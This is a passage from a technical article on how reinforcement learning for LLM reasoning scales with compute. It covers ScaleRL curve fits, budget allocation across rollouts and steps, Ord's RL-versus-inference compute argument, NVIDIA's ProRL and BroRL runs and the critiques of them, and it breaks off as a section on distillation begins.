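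A second set of experiments started from the full ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice in each run of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings differed by no more than 0.02, the margin of error the researchers estimated from three repeated runs. Reverting to lower precision or to DAPO's loss had little effect on the ceiling, though DAPO's loss was slower. The low ceilings in the first experiments may therefore have come partly from instability that several parts of the recipe can each prevent. Higher precision still helped in training Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters per token.

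Batch size, response length and model size had clearer effects. Each update in the standard run used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 responses, with a limit of about 14,000 tokens per response.

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | $B$ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch of 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Responses up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
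| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

A short comparison would have favored the wrong batch size. If both runs started at 0.20, these values imply that the standard batch leads by 0.58 to 0.41 at 10,000 GPU-hours and that the larger batch overtakes it only at about 45,000. Entropy followed nearly the same path at both batch sizes, so tracking it would not have revealed the difference either. Scout's advantage, by contrast, appeared early, as it passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute.

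### Predicting a 100,000-hour run

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and got a ceiling of 0.645. They then trained for another 50,000 GPU-hours, and the results stayed close to the curve. The full run used about six times as many GPU-hours as NVIDIA's ProRL and would take 52 days on 80 GPUs. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, did much worse, putting the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to nearly the same data.

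The prediction was easier than the doubling of compute suggests, because the model had already made most of its gains. With the values for the larger batch and a starting pass rate of 0.20, it would rise from 0.614 at 50,000 hours to 0.635 at 100,000. Repeating the gain from the previous doubling would have added nearly 6 points instead of 2, so the run still confirms that progress was levelling off. The researchers fitted the Scout run's curve to the first 16,000 hours and followed the run to 45,000. This was a harder test, because the same calculation gives a rise of about 4 points over that span.

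The 1,000 held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve doesn't predict performance on problems from other sources. With small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. In the largest run, however, scores on the 2024 AIME rose steadily.

Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned the ScaleRL model on reasoning examples before RL, processing about 32 billion tokens in all, so ScaleRL is also not a zero RL result. Early progress could look quite different for a base model, which would have to learn long reasoning during RL.

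### Straight lines and S-curves

Many researchers describe RL progress with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. This can agree with the ScaleRL curve for a while. At the midpoint, the curve's slope per tenfold increase in compute is

$$\frac{\ln 10}{4}\,B\,(A-R_0)\approx0.58\,B\,(A-R_0).$$

In the earlier example with $B=1$, that is 24 points. A straight line with this slope gives 0.55 at 16,000 hours, close to the curve's 0.53, but at 100,000 hours it gives 0.73, compared with the curve's 0.59.

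In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two shapes in zero RL runs from Qwen3-14B-Base. They fitted both to the first 200 steps and then trained to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over those 200 steps. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics tests.

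A model can improve steadily for a long time and still have a ceiling. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to sustain log-linear gains over many thousands of steps, but a log-linear trend alone doesn't show where the gains will end.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Even with the total compute fixed, a developer has to choose how many problems to use per step, how many rollouts to sample for each and how many steps to take. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this choice in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments, reported in March 2026. They measured the budget in rollouts:

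$$C=B_p\times n\times M$$

Here $B_p$ is the number of problems per step, $n$ is the number of rollouts per problem and $M$ is the number of steps. With 32 problems per step, a budget of 204,800 rollouts allows 800 steps with 8 rollouts per problem, or 50 steps with 128. The first option gives more updates, while the second gives a less noisy estimate of what works on each problem.

Small groups did best with a small budget, and the best group size grew with the budget until it levelled off. On problems that the starting model solved 30–60% of the time, it levelled off at 512 rollouts, and groups as large as 2,048 gave no further benefit.

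On hard problems, which the model solved at most 6.25% of the time, the best group size levelled off sooner, even though larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success. Larger groups helped the model solve a wider range of hard problems within four attempts, but they also used many rollouts on problems that gave little or no learning signal. For average accuracy, it was better to take more steps and learn from the problems the model could sometimes solve. On the easier problems, large groups mainly helped the model get all four attempts right.

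Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the advantage of large groups to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. By the end of training, the model almost never solved some of the easier problems, even though it had originally solved them at least 30% of the time. With the same budget, larger groups spread the gains more evenly across problems.

The number of problems per step mattered less than the number of rollouts per problem. On the easier set, changing it moved the final reward by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for rollouts. Khatri and colleagues had found no clear effect from rollouts per problem, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed.

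The best settings don't transfer directly to a new project. When the training set shrank from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size fell from 512 to 256, and larger groups led to overfitting. The experiments also started from instruction-tuned models rather than base models. Measuring compute in rollouts ignores differences in response length, although counting tokens led to similar conclusions.

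The experiments also help explain why researchers disagree about the KL penalty. Combining the penalty with a bonus for high entropy gave the best results on easier problems, where entropy tended to collapse, but made training unstable on hard problems.

### Model size and pre-training

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including both base and instruction-tuned versions. They modelled the error rate $L$, the share of wrong answers, as

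$$\log L=-k(N)\log C+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ is the training compute. $E(N)$ sets the overall level of the error rate, and $k(N)$ sets how quickly it falls as compute grows. If $k$ is 0.1, ten times as much compute multiplies the error rate by 0.79, so a model that got 50% of its answers wrong would get about 40% wrong.

Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the benefit of size diminished. The second formula describes this with an upper limit, $K_{\max}$, and a size, $N_0$, at which a model reaches half of that limit. If $N_0$ were 10 billion, a 32-billion-parameter model would reach 76% of the limit and a 72-billion-parameter model 88%. With little compute, however, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because the same compute allowed it more training steps.

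A fit to the smaller models predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's progress well, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models. But the formula assumes that the error rate can fall towards zero as compute grows, and that assumption failed in the 100,000-hour run. The formula is therefore best treated as a description of the range that Tan and colleagues tested.

They also found that, with the total number of training examples fixed, using fewer problems and repeating each one up to 25 times did no significant harm, while 100 repetitions caused overfitting. The gains from training were mostly in mathematics. Scores on code and science barely improved, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

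The amount of pre-training also affects how much a model gains from RL. Testing this with large language models would be very expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and fine-tuned them on sequences of possible moves, which served as reasoning. They then ran RL on chess puzzles with a single correct solution.

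Models that were better at predicting human moves after pre-training also solved more puzzles after RL. Models with more pre-training data improved faster for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text. They could usually fit only a straight line, because most of their runs ended well before any ceiling.

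In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The fitted formula gave about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, each at the budget where that size first became the best choice. These are shares of arithmetic operations, not GPU time. If RL used GPUs less efficiently than pre-training by as much as it did for DeepSeek, a 28% share would take about 83% of the GPU-hours.

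The best split between pre-training and RL also depends on whether the goal is accuracy with one attempt or within several. More RL kept raising accuracy with one attempt, but it hardly changed accuracy within 16 attempts, except for the smallest of the four models compared. Additional pre-training often raised accuracy within 16 attempts more than additional RL did.

Outside language models, whether scaling looks predictable can depend on how performance is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games. Average game scores were hard to extrapolate, so the researchers compared agents on the same levels and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the best model size grew about 2.7-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. In one game,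 however, the best size temporarily fell as compute increased, and the researchers doubt that every RL task has a scaling law.

### More RL or longer reasoning

A developer can also improve results by letting a trained model reason for longer. This uses more compute for every answer, whereas training compute is spent only once. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord concluded in late 2025 that it takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute to get the same improvement as from 100 times as much inference compute.

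His main evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both show AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale that covers a hundredfold increase. In one, more RL raises accuracy from about 33% to 66%. In the other, longer reasoning raises it from about 20% to 80%. Ord judged the RL line to be half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. If the slopes are $s_{\text{RL}}$ and $s_{\text{inf}}$, matching an $x$-fold increase in inference compute takes an RL increase of

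$$x^{\,s_{\text{inf}}/s_{\text{RL}}}.$$

When the ratio of slopes is 2, 100 becomes 10,000 and 3 becomes about 10.

Because the ratio is an exponent, small differences in reading the charts change the estimate a lot. A rise from 33% to 66% over a 100-fold increase is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so going from 20% to 80% would take about a 4,300-fold increase. A later OpenAI chart shows o1 and o3 rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which gives about 7,400-fold. Both figures support the order of magnitude, at least for OpenAI's early reasoning models on this competition.

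Ord also found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, as the formula predicts if o3 had ten times as much RL. GPT-5 showed a similar improvement over o3, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute and Ord infers a tenfold increase from the pattern itself.

Even with poor returns, RL was worth scaling up while it was a small part of the cost of training. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, doing ten times as much RL raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, it multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord took a chart from xAI as a sign that Grok 4 had already reached this point in July 2025. He estimated that RL would need a millionfold increase to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, and linked this to the small amount of information in each reward. Ord's original essay, *How Well Does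 RL Scale?*, expected one more cheap tenfold increase, while the paper a month later allowed for an increase of up to a hundredfold.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, and that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because the figure depends on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's paper partly addresses this with a later version of the o1 charts that labels the relative compute and confirms the hundredfold range, though the absolute amounts remain unknown.

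Epoch AI also argues that RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3, because ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If OpenAI's RL improved by that much while the returns to longer reasoning stayed the same, the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's formula would fall to 100-fold. However, the ScaleRL comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, and OpenAI may already have been using something better than GRPO. A better method can also cut the compute needed for every score by the same factor, which would leave the slope and Ord's ratio unchanged.

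A steep slope also doesn't help once a model nears its ceiling. With the standard ScaleRL values, the model needs only about 4.2 times as much compute to go from 20% to 80% of its total gain. But its ceiling is a pass rate of 0.61, so no amount of further training with the same recipe, model and data would raise its pass rate to 0.8 on those problems.

The cost of longer reasoning is also falling. On FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score in December, at roughly a third of the total cost. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold per year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small distilled models. Ord's cost problem therefore shrinks over time for any particular task,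 but users who want new abilities as soon as they appear still have to pay for long reasoning.

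## What prolonged RL runs show

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trained one small model for thousands of steps to test whether it would keep improving. The runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1. This model already wrote long chains of thought, so the runs can show how long RL keeps helping a model that already reasons, and whether that model starts solving problems it could not solve before, but not how reasoning emerges from a base model.

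NVIDIA released the work in three stages during 2025. It trained the first model for about 2,000 RL steps and the second, ProRL v2, for 3,000. BroRL then continued training the second model with many more rollouts per problem.

### The recipe

The first stage used about 136,000 problems, according to NVIDIA's technical report *Scaling Up RL*.

| Domain | Problems | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | Right or wrong |
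| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Partial credit |
| Science | 25,000 | Right or wrong |
| Code | 24,000 | Partial credit |
| Instruction following | 10,000 | Partial credit |

NVIDIA took its 96 types of puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a set of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. For science, it started with 274,000 problems that other researchers had extracted automatically from various sources, and kept those for which GPT-4o judged that R1's answer matched the original one. This filter removes many problems with faulty answers, but also problems that R1 couldn't solve.

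The researchers used GRPO with separate clipping limits, a very small KL penalty and dynamic sampling to drop uninformative problems. They sampled rollouts at a temperature of 1.2. In an early test, a temperature of 0.6 gave higher rewards at first, but both the reward and the AIME score then fell.

The most distinctive part of the recipe was the reference reset. As training moves the model away from its reference copy, the KL penalty increasingly resists further change. Each reset cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients and replaced the reference with the current model, which returned the penalty to zero. The penalty therefore limited how far the model moved between resets, but not how far it moved in total.

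### The eight runs

The first stage was a sequence of eight runs. The researchers watched the validation scores and intervened when something went wrong.

| Run | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four domains, without instruction following; limit of 8,000 tokens | Responses shrank to fit the limit, then grew as scores rose. Training later became unstable and scores fell. |
| 2 | Reset, same settings | Scores rose again while response length stayed about the same. |
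| 3 | Instruction-following problems added | Responses suddenly grew because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that didn't stop properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off. |
| 6 and 7 | 32 rollouts per problem instead of 16; two resets | Length and scores both rose again. |
| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens; back to 16 rollouts | Hard mathematics improved slightly and other domains improved more. |

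The researchers' main evidence for resets is that run 1's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply when they continued it without one. But a reset changes both the reference and the optimiser, and several resets also came with new data, new rewards or more rollouts. The runs therefore show that the whole procedure can get stalled training to improve again, but not which part is responsible.

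The validation set also included parts of the tests on which NVIDIA later reported results, such as the 2024 AIME, Codeforces and GPQA Diamond. The researchers never trained on those problems, but they used the scores to decide when to intervene, which probably inflates the final results slightly.

### What the first 16,000 GPU-hours bought

In return for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 H100s, NVIDIA reports average gains of 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 in logic puzzles. (Elsewhere, the same report gives 15.7 for mathematics, 25.9 for science and 22.0 for instruction following.)

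The puzzle gain, 54.8 points, is the largest and the hardest to interpret. The starting model did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in a box, as it had learned to do for mathematics, instead of in the required answer tags. Part of the gain therefore comes from a change of format. On harder types, such as games and grid patterns, the model often made no meaningful progress, which NVIDIA's researchers attribute to missing skills or background knowledge.

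### ProRL v2

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes several changes to the recipe in the second stage. This stage reset the reference model every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if progress stalled, but no longer cleared the optimiser state.

ProRL v2 also calculates advantages differently from GRPO. Both subtract the group's mean reward, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, while ProRL v2 divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose one of eight rollouts succeeds in one group and four of eight succeed in another. GRPO gives the single success an advantage of +2.65 and each of the four +1.00. These successes lie 0.875 and 0.5 above their group means, and ProRL v2 divides both by the same number, so the rare success counts 1.75 times as much as a common one instead of 2.65 times.

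The third change was a length penalty that NVIDIA switched on and off, for example for 100 updates on and 500 off. For a response of $t$ tokens and a limit of $T$, it adds a multiple of

$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\min}+\tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\big(1+\cos(\pi t/T)\big)$$

to the reward. If $\eta_{\max}$ is 0 and $\eta_{\min}$ is −1, a response at a quarter of the limit loses 0.15, one at half loses 0.5 and one at the limit loses 1. The penalty rises slowly for short responses, so it mostly affects long ones. Switching it off periodically gives the model room to lengthen its reasoning again.

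Progress was already slow between steps 2,000 and 3,000, when the average score rose from 60.1% to 61.7% in mathematics, from 51.4% to 52.0% in code and from 59.1% to 61.3% on puzzles.

### The plateau after 3,000 steps

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the 3,000-step model in two separate runs on 64 H100s. One run kept ProRL's 16 rollouts per problem, with 512 problems per step. The other used 512 rollouts per problem, with 128 problems per step. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports a longer version of the second run, and the last row of the table comes from that version.

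| Rollouts per problem | Extra steps | Extra hours | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 225 | 56 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 | 107 | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |
| 512 | 419 | 394 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 63.4 |

With 16 rollouts, the mathematics score barely changed after 134 hours of training, which used about 8,600 GPU-hours, over half as many as the first stage. With 512 rollouts, all three scores were higher after only 98 hours. The longer run kept improving, but it used about 25,200 GPU-hours, more than the first stage, to add 2.0 points in mathematics and 4.6 in code.

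Nearly all of the mathematics gain after 174 hours came from one small test, the 2024 AIME. The score on it rose from 49.6% to 57.5%, which alone added 1.32 points to the average of six tests, out of a total rise of 1.34. Scores on MATH and AMC, an easier American competition, fell slightly. The programming results are better evidence that 512 rollouts helped, because scores on all four tests improved. Across more than 10,000 test problems, the difference between the two methods after about 140 hours was statistically clear but only 0.33 percentage points.

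### Noisy updates as an explanation

Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that ProRL stalled because small groups leave too many possible outputs unsampled. They analyse a model that picks one token from a list in which some tokens are right and the rest wrong. One update changes the total probability of the right tokens, $Q_+$, by

$$\Delta Q_+=\frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c-S)\,Q_-A+(S-R_w)\,Q_+B+S\,(Q_+U_--Q_-U_+)\Big].$$

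Here $N$ is the number of samples, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $Q_-$ is the total probability of the wrong tokens. $R_c$ and $R_w$ are the rewards for right and wrong tokens. $A$ and $B$ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the right and wrong tokens that the model sampled, and $U_+$ and $U_-$ are the same sums for the tokens it didn't sample. $S$ is the sum of reward times probability over the sampled tokens. The first two terms can never be negative, but the third can.

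Suppose one right token has a probability of 0.4, another has 0.1, and 50 wrong tokens have 0.01 each. The rewards are +1 and −1, and the model samples only the second right token. Then $S$ is 0.1 and the bracket is $0.0045+0-0.00775=-0.00325$. Although the reward went to a right token, the total probability of right tokens fell because the update took more from the other right token than from all the wrong ones.

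Larger groups make this less likely. Sixteen draws usually miss a token with a probability of 0.01, while 512 draws miss it only 0.6% of the time. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, larger groups moved probability to the correct tokens faster. With very large groups, no correct token lost probability.

The analysis only loosely matches real training, where a response contains thousands of tokens and even 512 rollouts cover almost none of the possible responses to a hard problem. Along with the group size, Liu, Lu and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, a factor of about 2.8 if they measured batch size in rollouts. They didn't try other group sizes, so the benefit could begin well below 512.

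Larger groups also used the GPUs more efficiently. Generation was about twice as fast, at 72.4 responses per second instead of 36.5, partly because more responses to the same problem could share stored calculations. With updates included, the 512-rollout run processed only about 1.5 times as many responses per hour overall, based on the published totals.

Dynamic sampling kept 62% of the responses with 512 rollouts per prompt and 41% with 16. NVIDIA presents this as less wasted computation, but that overstates the saving. A group with 511 right answers and one wrong one passes the filter, but each right answer's reward is only 0.002 above the group's mean, so it contributes almost nothing to the update.

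### Exhausted problems as an explanation

The other explanation is that the model had learned most of what it could from its training problems. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) had ProRL v2 attempt each of the 136,000 problems 16 times. The model gave both right and wrong answers on only about a quarter of them, and the other 100,000 or so provided no learning signal.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 programs to generate new problems. Each program generates one kind of problem, such as sorting a list, integrating a function or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answer. It starts at its easiest level and adds a harder one, such as sorting a longer list, when the model gets at least 90% of the problems at the current top level right. It eventually drops the easiest levels.

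Training ProRL v2 on these problems raised its average over six tests of mathematics, code and logic by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing to train it on the old problems added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. NVIDIA supplied that model, and the 3,600 GPU-hours match the 56-hour row in the table above, so the second figure is probably from the same run and shouldn't be counted as independent evidence of the plateau.

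*RLVE* also changed the training recipe, so the new problems may not account for all of its gains. *Golden Goose* is a cleaner test because it kept NVIDIA's recipe and added about 700,000 problems to the old ones. To make each new problem, GPT-5 removed a few important steps from a worked solution and wrote plausible but wrong replacements. The model being trained had to pick the original steps from a list. This turns proofs and textbook explanations, which a program can't grade, into multiple-choice questions that it can.

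| Domain | Gain with old problems only (points) | Gain with new problems added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 2.71 |
| Code | 0.95 | 2.12 |
| Science | 0.13 | 3.48 |

Each run took about 1,100 GPU-hours. Most of the tests were not multiple choice, so the model had learned more than how to pick an option. But GPT-5, which is much stronger than the model being trained, chose the steps and wrong options. This adds outside information, so the method is closer to RL with a teacher's help than to a model improving alone.

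Adding new problems seems to have been a remedy that needed less compute than using larger groups. BroRL's first 98 hours took about 6,300 GPU-hours and added 0.9 points in mathematics, whereas *Golden Goose* added 2.7 points with about a sixth of the compute. Both gains are in average scores on the same six mathematics tests.

The explanations also overlap, because larger groups recover a little signal from problems that rarely give small groups any. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts is usually all correct, but a group of 512 almost always contains a failure. Nobody has tested both remedies together to see whether 512 rollouts still help when the problems are fresh.

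### Whether the recipe needed its extra parts

*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) started from the same distilled model but left out most of NVIDIA's additions. It ran GRPO for 4,380 steps with fixed settings and 8 rollouts per problem, with no KL penalty, resets or dynamic sampling. It kept only the higher upper clipping limit, at 0.28. Training stayed stable throughout, and average response length fell from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 without a length penalty.

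The final model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics tests, compared with 53.1% for ProRL v2. He and colleagues estimate that they used half as many tokens, assuming that every response reached the length limit and that dynamic sampling discarded half of ProRL's groups. They also trained only on mathematics, while ProRL trained one model on mathematics and four other domains. The result shows that a model can train for thousands of steps without resets, but it doesn't show that ProRL wasted half its compute. Mixing five domains with different rewards may have caused some of the instability that ProRL's resets fixed.

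*JustRL* also complicates the idea that ProRL ran out of problems. Its dataset had only about 17,000 problems, so 4,380 steps of 256 problems went through it about 66 times, whereas ProRL's first 2,000 steps, also of 256 problems, made fewer than four passes through its data. But how much a model can still learn from a problem depends on its success rate on that problem, not on how often it has seen it, and the *JustRL* model spent most of its training catching up with the level at which ProRL stalled. The two recipes ended within two points of each other in mathematics, so they may have been approaching a common limit for this model and this kind of problem.

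### The claim that ProRL expanded the boundary

NVIDIA claims that ProRL gave the model abilities that the starting model lacked. Its post on ProRL v2 reports that pass@k kept rising over thousands of steps and that the trained model had strong pass rates on tasks where the starting model had always failed. NVIDIA also reports that the model's outputs shared fewer word sequences with pre-training data, which it takes as a sign of "true innovation". Lower overlap is weak evidence of innovation, because a model can describe a familiar method in unusual words, and gibberish would also share few sequences with ordinary text.

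Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) checked the claim question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, giving the models 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test. Several of the researchers work at NVIDIA, and some also worked on ProRL.

| Model | Tests | Solved before and after RL | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ProRL model | Mathematics | 1,355 | 5 | 56 | 131 |
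| First ProRL model | Other | 1,045 | 31 | 107 | 674 |
| ProRL v2 | Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| ProRL v2 | Other | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

ProRL v2 gained 48 questions and lost 175. The extra training after the first model added 12 gains and 12 losses, so it let the model solve some new questions but didn't increase its total coverage.

The puzzles support NVIDIA's claim best. On three types, the first ProRL model still beat its starting model at the largest number of attempts: a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a planning task in which robot arms move boxes, and colouring a 20-point graph so that connected points differ. Other puzzles show only sharpening. On another graph-colouring task, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28% of questions with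 one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved only 30%, compared with 40%.

In the three favourable cases, ProRL trained on thousands of puzzles from the same generators that produced the test questions. The starting model had learned its reasoning from R1's solutions and may have seen few such puzzles, and it often used the wrong answer format. The results suggest that RL can teach a model an unfamiliar type of task, but they provide little evidence about whether it can extend a model's abilities in mathematics, where the starting model was already well trained.

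The losses in mathematics may partly reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than lost ability. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 28 of 30 problems within 8,192 attempts at each, and the first ProRL model solved 25. With that many attempts, even random guessing would solve each problem with 99.97% probability, and RL made the model's answers less varied, so it hit on fewer correct answers by luck. Over 32 responses per question, the average entropy of ProRL's final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 over the same training. ProRL's measures against entropy collapse therefore kept the wording varied but not the final answers.

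Lucky guesses probably don't explain every loss. Wu, Xuan and colleagues also measured the models' perplexity on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text's tokens higher probabilities. On the lost AIME problems, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 to 2.12, so the model had become less likely to write that reasoning. But perplexity also rose on problems that neither model solved, so some of the change may be a general drift in style.

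*MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested only problems that the starting model had failed in 1,024 attempts. Of 115 such problems, the first ProRL model solved 9 with the same number of attempts and ProRL v2 solved 11. DeepScaleR, a smaller RL run from the same distilled model, solved 6. Some of these successes could be luck, because a problem that the starting model solves once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 40% chance of being solved in a second set of 1,024. Prolonged RL may have slightly expanded the range of math problems the model can solve, but the extra thousand steps of ProRL v2 added only two problems.

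### Larger models and base models

ProRL's recipe stopped improving a stronger model much sooner. Lu, Acuna and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the average mathematics score rose from 68.2% to 71.7% in the first 333 steps, then fell to 70.4% over the next 156. When they instead added the new problems at step 333, the score reached 73.8% after 270 more steps. A stronger model solves more of the training problems every time at the start, so it probably runs out of problems to learn from sooner. The number of steps in a long run is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the model has learned.

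In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that uses 3.6 billion of its roughly 21 billion parameters per token. They trained it on questions from an Indian tutoring company, for about 5,000 steps with groups of 8 to 16 rollouts and then 700 steps with groups of 64 to 128. They needed only two H100s because they trained small added matrices equal to 0.15% of the model's parameters.

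Average accuracy on recent Indian entrance exams rose from 83.0% to 89.0%, and responses became 52–64% shorter on the four exams. On the newest one, from January 2026, the gain was only half a point, and the AIME score didn't change. Rastogi and colleagues don't give separate results for the two long phases or test pass@k at high $k$. Like ProRL's starting model, GPT-OSS-20B was already a reasoning model, so the experiment extends ProRL to a larger model but shares its main limitation.

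There is less evidence from base models. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues included Qwen2.5-7B in their smaller experiments with adaptive problems. When they trained it on sorting or multiplication problems with a low, fixed maximum difficulty, it eventually solved them all and the learning signal disappeared. Adaptive difficulty preserved the signal. A base model can therefore run out of useful problems, as happened in ProRL. Training on 256 kinds of problem also gave better results on 50 unseen kinds than training on 1, 4 or 16. However, these experiments were much shorter than ProRL and didn't test whether the reasoning boundary moved.

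*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short RL mainly changes formatting, while longer training adds a modest gain in reasoning. About 86% of the growth in the internal features it tracked came in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. One test used 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. These problems are too easy to show the limit of what the original model can solve, but they do show that a correct answer after RL doesn't imply a new ability.

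The longest runs from base models are R1-Zero and the first stage of Ring. Neither stalled as early as ProRL did on the 4-billion-parameter model, perhaps because a base model has more to learn from the same problems. DeepSeek also reset R1-Zero's reference model regularly, much as ProRL v2 later did. Tang and colleagues reported Ring's overall pass@1024, but not which problems the model learned to solve and which it could no longer solve. Tracking those changes in a large base model, on problems that stay difficult throughout training, would test NVIDIA's claim much better than any run that starts from a distilled model.

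## Starting from the base model or copying a stronger one

A laboratory that mainly wants a strong reasoning model can often copy an existing one. In distillation, a student model learns from the text or token probabilities of a stronger teacher, as ProRL's starting model did from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek and Ant Group each tried both zero RL and distillation on the same mid-sized base model, and the distilled version scored 15 to 26 points higher on the 2024 AIME than the zero-RL version. However, someone must first train the teacher with RL.

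### Four routes to a reasoning model

| Route | Who writes the training text | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Zero RL | The student | One reward per response |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning | The teacher | Every token of the teacher's text |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities at every token |
| Distillation followed by RL | The teacher, then the student | Every token, then one reward per response |

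Fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text written by a model. The lab has the teacher solve a large set of problems, usually discards the solutions with wrong answers, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. The lab needs only the teacher's text, which it can buy from a commercial service or download.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the response. The teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token, and the update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, presents this as combining the advantages of RL, where the student trains on its own text, and supervised fine-tuning, where it gets a signal at every token.

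### What the teacher adds at each token

A common version of on-policy distillation gives each token the score

$$a_t=\log\pi_T(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})-\log\pi_S(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}),$$

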